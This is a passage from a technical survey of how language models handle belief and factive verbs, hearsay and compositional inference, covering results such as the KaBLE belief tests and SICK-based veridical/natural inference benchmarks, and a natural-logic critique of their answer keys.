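A test that used only "believe" would make the problem look about half as bad as it is with "am certain", and it would miss the reversal with "doubt".

The models said yes to "Do I seriously doubt that X?" more often when X was false (69%) than when X was true (54%). Their answers seem to depend on whether the user is right, since someone who doubts X is right if X is false. Nguyen and Salim suggest instead that the models answer whether X is true rather than whether the user believes it, but that alone would produce more yes answers to the "doubt" question when X is true. With "believe", both explanations predict more yes answers when X is true, so a tester needs a verb like "doubt" to separate them.

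Wording can affect a model's accuracy even when the verb stays the same. Nguyen and Salim tested "I am N% confident that X" with N set to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Up to 80%, the five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims, and usually above 90%. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, while their accuracy on true claims barely changed. Perhaps the models treat 80% confidence as a report about the speaker but 100% confidence as a claim to be checked.

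Some of the official answers are open to question, though. "Remember that" is normally factive, because you can't remember that something was so if it wasn't. One false statement in the study is that the First Crusade aimed to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. If a user asks "Do I vaguely remember that?", a model can reasonably answer no because the statement is false. Other people would take "I vaguely remember" as just a hedge and answer yes. So some of the gap for "remember", the largest in the study, may come from models treating the verb as factive. That can't explain the gap for "am certain", which is nearly as large, because people can be certain of things that are false.

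The negated expressions have a different problem, because "no" can express agreement with a negative question in English. If someone says "I don't believe that X" and then asks "Do I not believe that X?", both "yes" and "no, you don't" can confirm the disbelief. The template, taken literally, also produces questions such as "Do I am certain that X?" Bad grammar makes small differences between expressions hard to interpret, though it would not alone explain why models do worse on false claims than on true ones.

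### What makes a model check the claim

The gap for "believe" averages 28 points but varies widely between models. The last column gives each model's accuracy on false claims after it was instructed not to check facts.

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, no fact-checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
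| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Three of the Qwen models account for almost two thirds of the average gap. Gemma 3 27B has practically no gap, and even the 4B version of Gemma does much better than Qwen's 9B. Within a family, larger models do better. The apparent exception, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. The gap varies about as widely between models (3 to 61 points) as between expressions, so the average could have been very different for another set of ten models.

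The confusion is visible in the models' written reasoning. When asked about the false statement on the First Crusade, which the user "supposed" to be true, Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question asks whether the statement is true. It answered no, pointing out that Muslims rather than Buddhists ruled the Holy Land. Another language model sorted a sample of 9,000 such explanations and found this kind of fact-checking in 43% of them. When the claim was false, explanations with fact-checking led to the official answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for explanations without it.

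That could be a coincidence, if the same prompts tend to cause both fact-checking and wrong answers. So Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the prompt that required, permitted or ruled out fact-checking. Accuracy on false claims changed as follows:

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Not your job to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
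| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

All three instructions also reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief, so the reminder alone can't explain why one instruction helped so much and another did harm. It may explain the modest improvement in the "may check" column. Most of the models evidently could answer the belief question but failed because they mistook it for a different one.

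The experiments inside the models are less conclusive. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next one a model produces. In nine of the ten models, the claim received significantly more attention on questions the model got wrong. Nguyen and Salim then weakened that attention while the models were answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognising false statements when asked about truth fell only from 83% to 80%. But in the other nine models it made little difference or slightly harmed performance, so attention to the claim may be more a result of fact-checking than its cause.

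Nguyen and Salim tested ten models, none of which was a closed commercial model or among the strongest models of late 2026. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B already do so well that the strongest models may well confirm a plainly stated belief almost every time. A tester should still check this with "am certain" and "doubt" as well as "believe".

### "Thinks" in stories about false beliefs

KaBLE states the belief in the prompt, but in a false-belief story the model has to infer it from what the character has seen. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back, and the story ends "David thinks the wine is in the". The right continuation is "garage", although the wine is in the fridge. In a second version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right continuation is "fridge".

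Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They took the place to which a model gave the higher probability as its answer. Average accuracy was 56%, not much better than guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. People in an earlier study got about 83% of the same passages right. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move.

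Half the passages ended with a sentence like "David looks for the wine in the" instead of "David thinks the wine is in the". The correct location is the same for both endings. But people and most models chose the original location (the garage) more often after "thinks", whether or not David had seen the wine being moved. This tendency leads to more correct answers when David was out of the room and more mistakes when he was in it.

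A possible explanation is that "thinks" suggests that the person is wrong, because a speaker who accepts that the wine is in the fridge, and that David is aware of it, would normally say that he *knows* it is there. Linguists call this suggestion an anti-presupposition. It is weaker than an entailment, since "David thinks it's in the fridge, and he's right" is not a contradiction.

The effect of "thinks" on people was close to the middle of the range for the models, but what the character had seen affected people much more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues infer that a learner could pick up the hint in "thinks" just from how people use the word, while tracking who saw what may take something more. The claim about "thinks" is plausible, but the claim about tracking beliefs is based on models that are small and dated by late 2026. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for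 every tenfold increase in size, so larger models may not have the same limit. However, some larger models that the researchers tested separately did no better, with Llama 3 70B reaching 73%.

Comparing "thinks" with "looks for" also tests an idea about factive verbs only indirectly, because the two sentences differ in more than factivity. One describes a state of mind and the other a search, and somebody who reads "David looks for the wine in the" may expect David to find it. A cleaner test would compare "thinks" with "knows" in the stories where David saw the move. Both sentences should then end in "fridge", so if "garage" were more likely after "thinks" than after "knows", the obvious explanation would be that "thinks" suggests the belief may be false.

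### How much models trust hearsay

Readers usually believe the claims that news reports attribute to people. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used probabilities to measure how far a model does the same, which a yes-or-no label can't show.

Each test item starts with a scene and a hypothesis, and the model estimates how likely the hypothesis is. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained. Separate prompts add information that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. News of a water festival nearby, for instance, would make rain less likely. These prompts introduce the added information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The first wording presents it as fact, since "learn" is normally factive, and the second presents it as hearsay.

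Jhang measured how far the new information moved the estimate in the expected direction:

movement = ½ × (probability after supporting information − probability after opposing information)

The model's original estimate drops out of the formula. A movement of 25 points means that the two probabilities are 50 points apart.

Jhang tested 13 models in 15 setups. Information presented as fact moved each of them in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Hearsay had a significantly smaller effect in 13 of the 15 setups. The table shows a selection, including the newest commercial models and both exceptions.

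| Model | Movement when stated as fact | Reduction when reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 18.7 | −0.6 |

The other models were Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 4 26B, GLM-4 9B, Xing 4.0 29B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are recent, but their makers offer more capable models.

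Those three moved 79% to 86% as far after an anonymous remark as they did after a stated fact. This resembles the human veridicality bias, but it is not clearly a mistake. Most things that people say about an everyday scene are true, so a sensible listener should move most of the way. Jhang had no human estimates for comparison and makes no claim about how much hearsay should be discounted. The experiment shows that most of the models respond differently to fact and hearsay, but not whether the difference is the right size.

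Models differed in whether the discount was larger for reports that supported the hypothesis or for reports that opposed it. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it was larger for opposing reports. The effect of opposing information fell from 24.7 to 16.5 points, while that of supporting information fell from 25.9 to 23.3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the low-effort Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern. With OLMo 2 7B, the discount was larger for supporting reports. The effect of supporting information fell from 14.4 to 4.7 points, while that of opposing information stayed at about 26. Jhang ran no separate significance tests on these differences, so they are only suggestive.

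One scene involved two college football players, with the added information that the players were all ten years old. When the prompt presented this as fact, Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate for the hypothesis from 80% to 0%. When the prompt presented it only as somebody's remark, the estimate rose to 100%. The model apparently discounted the remark as absurd, which is reasonable but doesn't obviously justify a higher estimate.

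Movements in the wrong direction were generally more common with hearsay. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, their share rose from 7.9% to 12.5%. Some of these movements are small fluctuations between separate answers, and some may come from the wording, because "someone said" can refer to an unnamed informant or to a person in the scene. A player's joke that everyone on the field is ten is different evidence from a witness's report of the same thing.

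### Events that may never have finished

The gap between what a sentence implies and what probably happened is not limited to verbs with a complement. Compare these two inferences:

- Ann was pushing a cart, so Ann pushed a cart.
- Ann was building a house, so Ann built a house.

The first inference is valid, but the second is not, because Ann may have run out of money when she had only built the walls. Both use the form "was ...-ing", so the difference must come from the kind of event. Someone who has spent any time pushing a cart has pushed a cart, but someone who has spent time building a house may not have built one. Crossing a street, writing a novel and drawing a circle are like building a house, because they all have a built-in end point.

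The linguist David Dowty called this the imperfective paradox in the 1970s. It seems paradoxical because we describe what Ann was doing in terms of a house that may never exist. Dowty proposed that "Ann was building a house" is true if she would finish the house in every situation that continues normally from that moment, even if the real world isn't one of those situations.

On this account, the sentence draws attention to the normal course of events, in which Ann built the house, so a reader or a model might wrongly infer that she did. As with "said" or "was able to", the conclusion is often a good guess but not an entailment.

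"Was ...-ing" behaves like a veridical operator with "push a cart" and like a neutral one with "build a house", so it has no single signature in the sense used for verbs. A fair test needs both kinds of event, because otherwise a model could get full marks by always giving the same answer. It should also include events that usually get finished, such as crossing a street, and events that often go unfinished, such as writing a novel. The correct label is neutral for both, so a model that infers "crossed the street" but not "wrote a novel" is probably relying on how often such events are finished.

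## Natural inference and what separates it from veridical inference

The inference from "Ann was pushing a cart" to "Ann pushed a cart" involves no embedding verb, so it is called a natural inference in recent tests. The name is only a few years old and is easy to misunderstand.

### Where the name comes from

In 2021, Yanaka and colleagues built two datasets that combine a veridical inference, from f(s) to s, with a second inference, from s to another sentence s'. In one, a computer grammar generated sentences full of "and", "or" and "not", with inferences like "Henry and Daniel found Elliot, John and Fred", so "Henry found John". In the other, the second inference came from an existing collection of picture descriptions, and they called it "naturalistic inference" to distinguish it from the synthetic kind. In 2023, Fu and Frank used only the picture descriptions and named their two primitives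 "veridical inference" and "natural inference". So "natural" probably first described where the sentences came from, rather than a way of reasoning. In *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024), Fu and Frank called the second primitive "customary NLI" instead.

Neither name separates it well from natural language inference (NLI), which is the task of labelling a premise and a hypothesis. Both primitives are instances of that task. The task doesn't even settle what its labels mean. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, compare three definitions of "A entails B":

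- A is false or B is true. This is the "if" of elementary logic, and it leaves no room for neutral pairs, because a neutral pair would need B to be both true and false.
- B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. An impossible premise then entails every hypothesis and also contradicts it.
- The same, but A must also be possible. This suits datasets made from photo captions, since whatever a photo shows has happened.

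The choice affects veridical and natural inference alike.

Natural logic is a proof system with rules for deriving one sentence from another by replacing words or phrases. Programs such as *MonaLog* (2019) use it to solve NLI problems, but a model can draw a natural inference without it.

### The sentence pairs

The picture descriptions come from SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge). *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (2014) introduced this dataset as a test for programs that compute a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its words. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes how its makers simplified captions of everyday scenes and derived new sentences from them by rule, for example by adding a negation or switching to the passive. Five crowd workers judged each of the 9,927 sentence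 pairs, and the majority decided the label.

SICK contains no modals or implicative verbs, which makes it convenient for testing veridical inference. When a tester puts "Someone realized that" in front of a SICK sentence, no other embedding verb is likely to affect the inference.

Fu and Frank use two types of SICK pair. A lexical step replaces a word with a related one, and a structural step switches between active and passive. They give these examples:

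| | Entailed | Not entailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical | A boy is jumping into the water → A kid is jumping into the water | A woman is smiling → A man is smiling |
| Structural | The detective follows a man → A man is being followed by the detective | A fish is being sliced by a man → a sentence about a cat that jumps into a box |

The last pair is a poor test of structure. Its two sentences have almost nothing in common, so a model can reject the inference without parsing the passive. A better test would keep the content words and change who does what, as in the inference from "The detective follows a man" to "The detective is being followed by a man". SICK has at least one similar pair, in which a monkey is riding a bike in one sentence and "a bike is being ridden over a monkey" in the other.

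The line between lexical and structural steps isn't sharp either. Yanaka and colleagues classify the inference from "The woman is putting makeup on the man" to "A man's face is being painted by a woman" as structural, but the reader also has to accept that putting on makeup counts as painting a face.

### Errors in the labels

Kalouli and colleagues relabelled the whole of SICK. They kept the original label where enough logic-based programs agreed with it, which settled about two thirds of the pairs, and labelled the other 3,138 by hand. They allowed separate labels for strict logic and for common sense. For example, "The woman is cutting a tomato" does not strictly entail that she is slicing it, because she might be cutting it into squares, but most people would accept the inference. The strict labels compare with the original ones as follows:

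| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | 2,537 | 241 | 36 |
| Neutral | 49 | 4,801 | 699 |
| Contradiction | 5 | 34 | 1,413 |

The remaining 112 pairs were ungrammatical or absurd. The researchers say that about 9% of the labels changed, but the changes in the table add up to 1,064 pairs, or 11%.

Not all of these were clearly errors. About two thirds of the changes turn neutral into contradiction, and many of those probably follow a guideline that treats two sentences as describing the same people and event wherever possible. Under this guideline, "A woman is walking" contradicts "A man is walking", although the two are not contradictory by the usual definition, since both people can be walking at once. Still, SICK needed some consistent policy. *NeuralLog* (2021) points out that the original label is neutral for a man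 folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one, but contradiction for a man playing a guitar and a man not playing one.

Corrections to SICK can also be wrong. Kalouli and colleagues report problems with roughly 100 of about 400 reviewed pairs on which an earlier partial correction differed from SICK.

A test with two labels doesn't distinguish neutral from contradiction, so only 331 of the label changes matter, about 3% of the dataset. Most of these are pairs that lose the entailment label, as about a tenth of the pairs that originally had it do. Half of the pairs Yanaka and colleagues sampled are entailments, so if they otherwise picked pairs at random, about 5% of their natural inferences have the wrong label by the strict standard. Their own example, which infers "A person is combing the fur of a cat" from "A person is brushing a cat", may be one of these. They also reuse every pair with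 30 verbs, which copies any mistake into many composite items.

Fu and Frank (2024) used all three labels, so confusion between neutral and contradiction also matters for their test. They had two annotators check 200 items, and the annotators disagreed with the SICK-based label a total of 24 times, more often because a sentence was ambiguous or a word could be taken loosely than because the label was clearly wrong.

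### What each inference depends on

The inference from "Tom managed to catch his dog" to "Tom caught his dog" depends on the signature of "manage to" and on whether that verb is under a negation. It doesn't depend on facts about dogs or catching, so it also holds with a made-up verb, and "Tom managed to florp his dog" entails "Tom florped his dog".

For natural inference, it is the other way round. "Tom caught his dog" entails "Tom caught his pet" because of what "dog" and "pet" mean, and a tester can label the pair before choosing any embedding verb. (The verb does matter once the sentence goes back underneath it, but that is a question about combining the two inferences.)

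A tester can therefore change one inference without changing the other. In 2024 Fu and Frank combined 21 verbs with 2,130 SICK pairs to make 44,730 composite items. A model that fails on most items with "refuse", whatever the pair, has probably not learned the verb, and one that fails on "dog" and "pet" under every verb has probably not learned that pair. If a model gets both inferences right separately but fails on the composite item, it has trouble combining them. Fu and Frank also replaced "manage" with the invented word "blicke", and word pairs like "dog" and "pet" with other invented words, without changing any labels. This works only because the label of each inference doesn't depend on the wording of the other.

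The independence has limits. One of the 21 verbs is "remain", which the researchers class as negative. "The fish remains to be sliced" does imply that nobody has sliced it yet. But "A man remains to catch his dog" means, if anything, that he stays behind to catch it, and it doesn't imply that he fails. The complement's content can also matter if it is true in every situation. "Tom hopes that two and two make four" entails that they do, although "hope" is not veridical. Captions of everyday scenes avoid that problem, but human readers can still consider how plausible the complement is, so the separation is less clean in their judgments than in the answer key.

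### Whether the units are really primitive

Veridical inference and natural inference are both complicated. To draw a veridical inference, a reader has to find the verb's complement, tell "forget to" from "forget that", notice any negation and sometimes take account of tense. The tests make most of these steps unnecessary. Yanaka and colleagues put nearly every verb into the frame "Someone ... that" and match the complement's tense to the verb's, so a model has little to learn except which verbs are veridical.

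Natural inference is harder to reduce to one skill. In an example from the same paper, the reader has to infer "An animal was jumping" from "There was a wild deer jumping a fence". This means going from "deer" to "animal", dropping "wild" and the fence, and rearranging the sentence. Other pairs depend on synonyms, passives or knowledge of the world. Researchers often want to know about such skills individually. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled part of a different NLI dataset by hand with the types of inference involved, to see which types were hardest for models.

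This matters if we want to conclude that a model knows the parts but can't combine them. If one of the parts is itself a combination, the model may have memorized it whole, and we have learned little about what it can do with real parts. An average can also hide a weakness on one type of inference. In the standard setup of the 2024 study by Fu and Frank, RoBERTa got 99.96% of veridical inferences and 94.36% of natural inferences right. We can't tell from the second figure whether the errors were spread evenly or mostly involved, say, passives.

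A unit doesn't have to be simple to serve as a unit. Suppose we want to know whether a child can add two products, as in 6 × 7 + 8 × 9. Multiplication is not a simple skill, but if the child gives 42 and 72 when asked for each product and then can't give the sum, the problem is the addition. The tester needs evidence that the child can do those particular multiplications. Fu and Frank collected this kind of evidence by testing the model on the two primitives behind each composite item. In the standard setup it got both right for about 98% of the items, so unlearned primitives can explain very few of its failures to combine them.

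Holding a primitive inference fixed is enough as long as it stays the same in the composite item. This is the case when the model learns that "A boy is jumping into the water" entails "A kid is jumping into the water" and the composite item uses the same two sentences. In the harder version of Fu and Frank's 2023 test, the sentence changes, and the model must first extract the step from "boy" to "kid". If the model then fails, the cause could be the extraction or the combination, and a tester would have to check the new natural inference separately to find out which.

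### Inferences that the tests leave out

Fu and Frank restricted natural inference to lexical and structural steps so that they could control the data, but this leaves out much of what people infer from a text. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kim, who read the reviews of a paper and then "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake". Readers conclude that Kim found the reviews unpleasant, although no word in the sentence means that.

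The researchers call such conclusions implied entailments. An explicit entailment follows from the words and grammar, while an implied one takes an additional step, such as applying knowledge of the world or recognising a figure of speech. They built a dataset of 10,000 premises and 40,000 hypotheses to test the difference. T5-XXL, trained on the large photo-caption dataset SNLI, recognised 94% of the explicit entailments but only 50% of the implied ones. T5-XXL is an old model, but the gap shows that a model can do well on explicit inferences without doing well on implied ones.

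Many implied entailments are conversational implicatures rather than strict entailments. If Sophie answers a party invitation with "I am too tired", she suggests that she won't come, but she can still add that she would love to come anyway. Because such suggestions can be withdrawn, there is good reason to leave implied entailments out of a test whose labels must follow from the meanings of the parts.

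The distinction between explicit and implied also applies to veridical inference. Readers conclude that Kim actually ate cheesecake, and that is a step from "had to" to its complement. It isn't strictly valid, because the shop might have been closed. So there are four kinds of inference, illustrated here with simpler sentences:

| | Explicit | Implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veridical | Kim managed to eat a cake → Kim ate a cake | Kim had to go and eat a cake → Kim ate a cake |
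| Natural | Kim ate a cake → Kim ate something | Kim read the reviews and ate a whole cake → The reviews upset Kim |

The tests that combine veridical and natural inference cover only explicit inferences. Under their rules, "Kim had to go and eat a cake" would not entail "Kim ate something", although many readers would readily draw that conclusion.

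## Which rules for combining the two inferences are valid

In the tests that combine veridical and natural inference, a program produces the answer key for tens of thousands of composite items by looking up the labels of each item's two primitives in a table. Only two of the combinations in the table follow from logic alone. Most of the others are sensible defaults, but the entries for negative verbs such as "fail to" are wrong for several ordinary types of sentence.

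### The two answer keys

Yanaka and colleagues (2021) and Fu and Frank (2023) used the same key, which has two labels and four rows. The examples are variations on one from the 2021 paper.

| f(s) → s | s → s' | f(s) → s' | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| entailment | entailment | entailment | Jo knows that Ann and Bob left → Bob left |
| entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment | Jo knows that Ann or Bob left → Bob left |
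| non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment | Jo hopes that Ann and Bob left → Bob left |
| non-entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment | Jo hopes that Ann or Bob left → Bob left |

Fu and Frank (2024) paired three labels with three types of verb, which gives nine combinations. Their positive verbs include "manage" and "dare", their neutral verbs include "try" and "hope", and their negative verbs include "fail", "forget" and "refuse".

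| Row | Verb | s → s' | f(s) → s' | Items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | positive | entailment | entailment | 5,976 |
| 2 | positive | neutral | neutral | 5,544 |
| 3 | positive | contradiction | contradiction | 5,520 |
| 4 | neutral | entailment | neutral | 5,976 |
| 5 | neutral | neutral | neutral | 5,544 |
| 6 | neutral | contradiction | neutral | 5,520 |
| 7 | negative | entailment | contradiction | 3,735 |
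| 8 | negative | neutral | neutral | 3,465 |
| 9 | negative | contradiction | entailment | 3,450 |

The nine rows reduce to three rules. If the verb is positive, the combined inference has the same label as s → s'. If the verb is neutral, the label is always neutral. If the verb is negative, the label of s → s' changes from entailment to contradiction, or from contradiction to entailment.

Yanaka and colleagues base the four-row key on the transitivity of entailment (if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C). Fu and Frank present the same four rows as the logical "and", so that true and false gives false. But transitivity supports only the row where both steps are entailments. If either step fails, we can't get from f(s) to s' by way of s, but f(s) may still entail s' for another reason.

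### The two rows that are laws of logic

Row 1 combines a positive verb with an entailment. In any situation where f(s) is true, s is true because the verb is positive, and s' is then true because s entails s'. So f(s) entails s'.

The proof of row 3, which combines a positive verb with a contradiction, is almost the same. Wherever f(s) is true, s is true, and wherever s is true, s' is false. So f(s) and s' are never true together.

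These proofs hold for any positive verb and any pair of sentences, as long as the words keep the same reference throughout. If "a man" refers to one man in s and another in s', sentences that would otherwise contradict each other can both be true. The labels of the primitives also have to be right. Fu and Frank class "begin" as positive, but "Ann began to build a house" doesn't entail that she built one, so row 1 would give the wrong label for "Ann built a building".

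Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, list what the three labels guarantee for any three sentences P, H and Z:

- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z.
- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.
- If P is neutral towards H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z.
- If P is neutral towards H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z.

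With f(s) as P, s as H and s' as Z, the first two rules are rows 1 and 3. The last two are weaker than the key's rows for neutral verbs, since each rules out one label and leaves two. They hold because if P is neutral towards H, both are true in some situation. If H entails Z, Z is also true in that situation, so P can't contradict Z. If H contradicts Z, Z is false in that situation, so P can't entail Z.

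The list has no rule for when P contradicts H, as it does with a negative verb, or for when P entails H but H is neutral towards Z (row 2).

Li and colleagues needed rules without exceptions because they trained models on unlabelled sentences by penalising them whenever their answers about three sentences broke a rule. Before this training, models often broke the rules. When a BERT classifier that scored about 90% on SNLI judged that P entailed H and that H contradicted Z, it failed to judge that P contradicted Z in 46% of cases, violating the rule behind row 3. The extra training greatly reduced such violations.

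### Positive and neutral verbs

The rule in row 2, that a positive verb with a neutral pair gives neutral, is not valid. Take "Jo knows that Ann left", with "Ann left" as s and "Jo believes that Ann left" as s'. Ann could have left with or without Jo believing it, so s is neutral towards s'. But Jo can't know that Ann left without believing it, so the composite item is an entailment. If we change s' to "Nobody knows that Ann left", the pair is still neutral, but the composite item is a contradiction.

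The row fails in these cases because f(s) contains more information than s, and the extra information can determine whether s' is true. The same can happen with infinitives. "Ana dared to enter the cave" entails that she acted bravely, whereas "Ana entered the cave" doesn't determine whether she did.

Row 4, which assigns neutral when a neutral verb is combined with an entailment, can give the wrong label. "Tom caught his dog" entails "Tom has a dog". "Tom tried to catch his dog" also implies that he has one, because the presupposition of "his dog" projects. The right label is therefore entailment, at least on the normal reading.

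The row can also fail without a presupposition. "A girl in a red dress jumped" entails "A girl wore a red dress", and so does "A girl in a red dress tried to jump", because "in a red dress" describes the girl whether or not she jumped.

The same sentence is a counterexample to row 6, in which a neutral verb and a contradiction give neutral. "A girl in a red dress jumped" contradicts "No girl wore a red dress", and so does "A girl in a red dress tried to jump". In a counterexample to row 5, "Jo hopes that Ann left" entails "Somebody hopes that Ann left", although the complement "Ann left" is neutral towards that conclusion.

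These four rows are still reasonable for the sentences in the tests. In 2021 and 2023 the main clause was usually just "Someone" and a verb, and the hypotheses described the scene, not what anybody knew or hoped, so the main clause rarely added anything relevant. Yanaka and colleagues asked crowd workers about a sample of their items, and the majority answer matched the key for 98.8% of those that paired a veridical verb with a non-entailment. The 2024 test is somewhat more open to exceptions, because with an infinitive the subject of s is outside the verb's complement.

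### Negative verbs

After a negative verb, we know that s is false, so we need to know what follows from not-s. But the label of the natural inference covers only what follows from s. The key relies on two invalid assumptions to fill this gap, that when s is false, anything s guarantees is false and anything s excludes is true.

Row 7 says that a negative verb with an entailment gives contradiction. This is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, as in "If it's a dog, it's an animal; it isn't a dog; so it isn't an animal." Take "Tom failed to catch his dog":

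- "Tom caught his dog" entails "Tom caught a pet", so the key says that "Tom failed to catch his dog" contradicts "Tom caught a pet". But he may have caught his cat, so the right label is neutral.
- "Tom caught his dog" entails "Tom has a dog", so by the key "Tom failed to catch his dog" contradicts "Tom has a dog". In fact it implies that he has one.

In row 9, a negative verb with a contradiction gives entailment. "Tom caught his dog" contradicts "Tom has no dog", so by the key "Tom failed to catch his dog" would entail "Tom has no dog", which is absurd.

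A less odd example is "Tom failed to catch only big fish". "Tom caught only big fish" contradicts "Tom caught only small fish", so by the key, his failure entails that he caught only small fish. But he may have caught some of each, or nothing. Row 9 works when s and s' are the only two possibilities, as with "Tom stayed awake" and "Tom did not stay awake".

Under row 8, a negative verb with a neutral pair gives neutral. "Tom caught a pet" is neutral towards "Tom caught a dog", since the pet may have been a cat. But if Tom failed to catch any pet, he didn't catch a dog, assuming the dog is somebody's pet, so the right label is contradiction. This error arises whenever s' is a more specific version of s.

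Two rules for negative verbs are valid:

- If s' entails s, then f(s) contradicts s'. Wherever f(s) is true, s is false, so s' can't be true either.
- If not-s entails s', then f(s) entails s'. Wherever f(s) is true, not-s is true, and therefore so is s'.

So the label of s → s' alone does not determine the composite item's label. A better key would also have to record whether s' entails s and whether not-s entails s'.

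### The seven relations of natural logic

We can keep track of this information with natural logic, which derives sentences from one another by replacing words or phrases. Karttunen's *From Natural Logic to Natural Reasoning* traces it back to Aristotle's syllogisms. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning (2009) replace the three NLI labels with seven relations. For two sentences x and y, we can define each relation by the situations in which x and y are true. MacCartney and Manning assume that neither sentence is always true or always false.

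| Relation of x to y | Definition | Word example | NLI label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| equivalence | true in the same situations | couch, sofa | entailment |
| forward entailment | x entails y, but y doesn't entail x | crow, bird | entailment |
| negation | never both true, never both false | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| alternation | never both true, sometimes both false | cat, dog | contradiction |
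| reverse entailment | y entails x, but x doesn't entail y | European, French | neutral |
| cover | sometimes both true, never both false | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| independence | none of the above | hungry, hippo | neutral |

Cover is the least familiar relation. Everything is either an animal or nonhuman, and a crow is both.

To chain two inferences, MacCartney and Manning use an operation called join. If x stands in relation R to y, and y stands in relation S to z, the join of R and S gives the possible relations of x to z:

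R joined with S = all pairs (x, z) for which there is some y such that x R y and y S z

For example, joining two forward entailments gives a forward entailment, which is row 1 without the equivalences. A forward entailment joined with an alternation gives an alternation, as in row 3. But joining two alternations can give different relations. Petrol is not water and water is not gasoline, yet petrol is gasoline. If we replace "gasoline" with "diesel", the two premises still hold, but petrol and diesel exclude each other.

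Of the 49 possible joins, 32 give a single relation and 17 leave several relations possible. In a chain of randomly picked relations, it takes five joins on average before nothing is known about how the first and last expressions are related.

MacCartney and Manning also specify how f(s) relates to s for each signature:

| Verb | Signature | Relation of f(s) to s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| manage to | +/− | equivalence |
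| force to | +/0 | forward entailment |
| forget to | −/+ | negation |
| refuse to | −/0 | alternation |
| want to | 0/0 | independence |

"Fail to" has the same signature as "forget to", so f(s) is the negation of s. We can join negation with each of the seven relations and compare the results with the nine-row key. In the next table, the premise is "Tom failed to catch a dog", meaning he caught none, and s is "Tom caught a dog".

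| Hypothesis s' | Relation of s to s' | Label in the key | Label from the join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A dog was caught by Tom | equivalence | contradiction | contradiction |
| Tom caught an animal | forward entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| Tom caught no dog | negation | entailment | entailment |
| Tom caught only cats | alternation | entailment | neutral |
| Tom caught a poodle | reverse entailment | neutral | contradiction |
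| Tom caught no poodle | cover | neutral | entailment |
| Tom caught a cat | independence | neutral | neutral |

The key is right for three relations and wrong for four. It would need to use the finer relations to fix this, because each of rows 7, 8 and 9 covers cases with different correct labels, so no single entry could be right for the whole row.

MacCartney and Manning don't discuss this key, which appeared 15 years later. The comparison and counterexamples above were worked out here from the definitions, not taken from a published critique.

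With "refuse to", less is certain, because someone who doesn't do a thing hasn't necessarily refused to do it. The joins still give contradiction for equivalence and reverse entailment, and entailment for negation and cover. For the other three relations, they leave at least two labels possible, and sometimes all three. For instance, accepting an offer is one way of responding to it, and so is refusing to accept it. "Ann refused to accept the offer" therefore entails "Ann responded to the offer", but row 7 gives contradiction.

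### Why negative verbs reverse entailments

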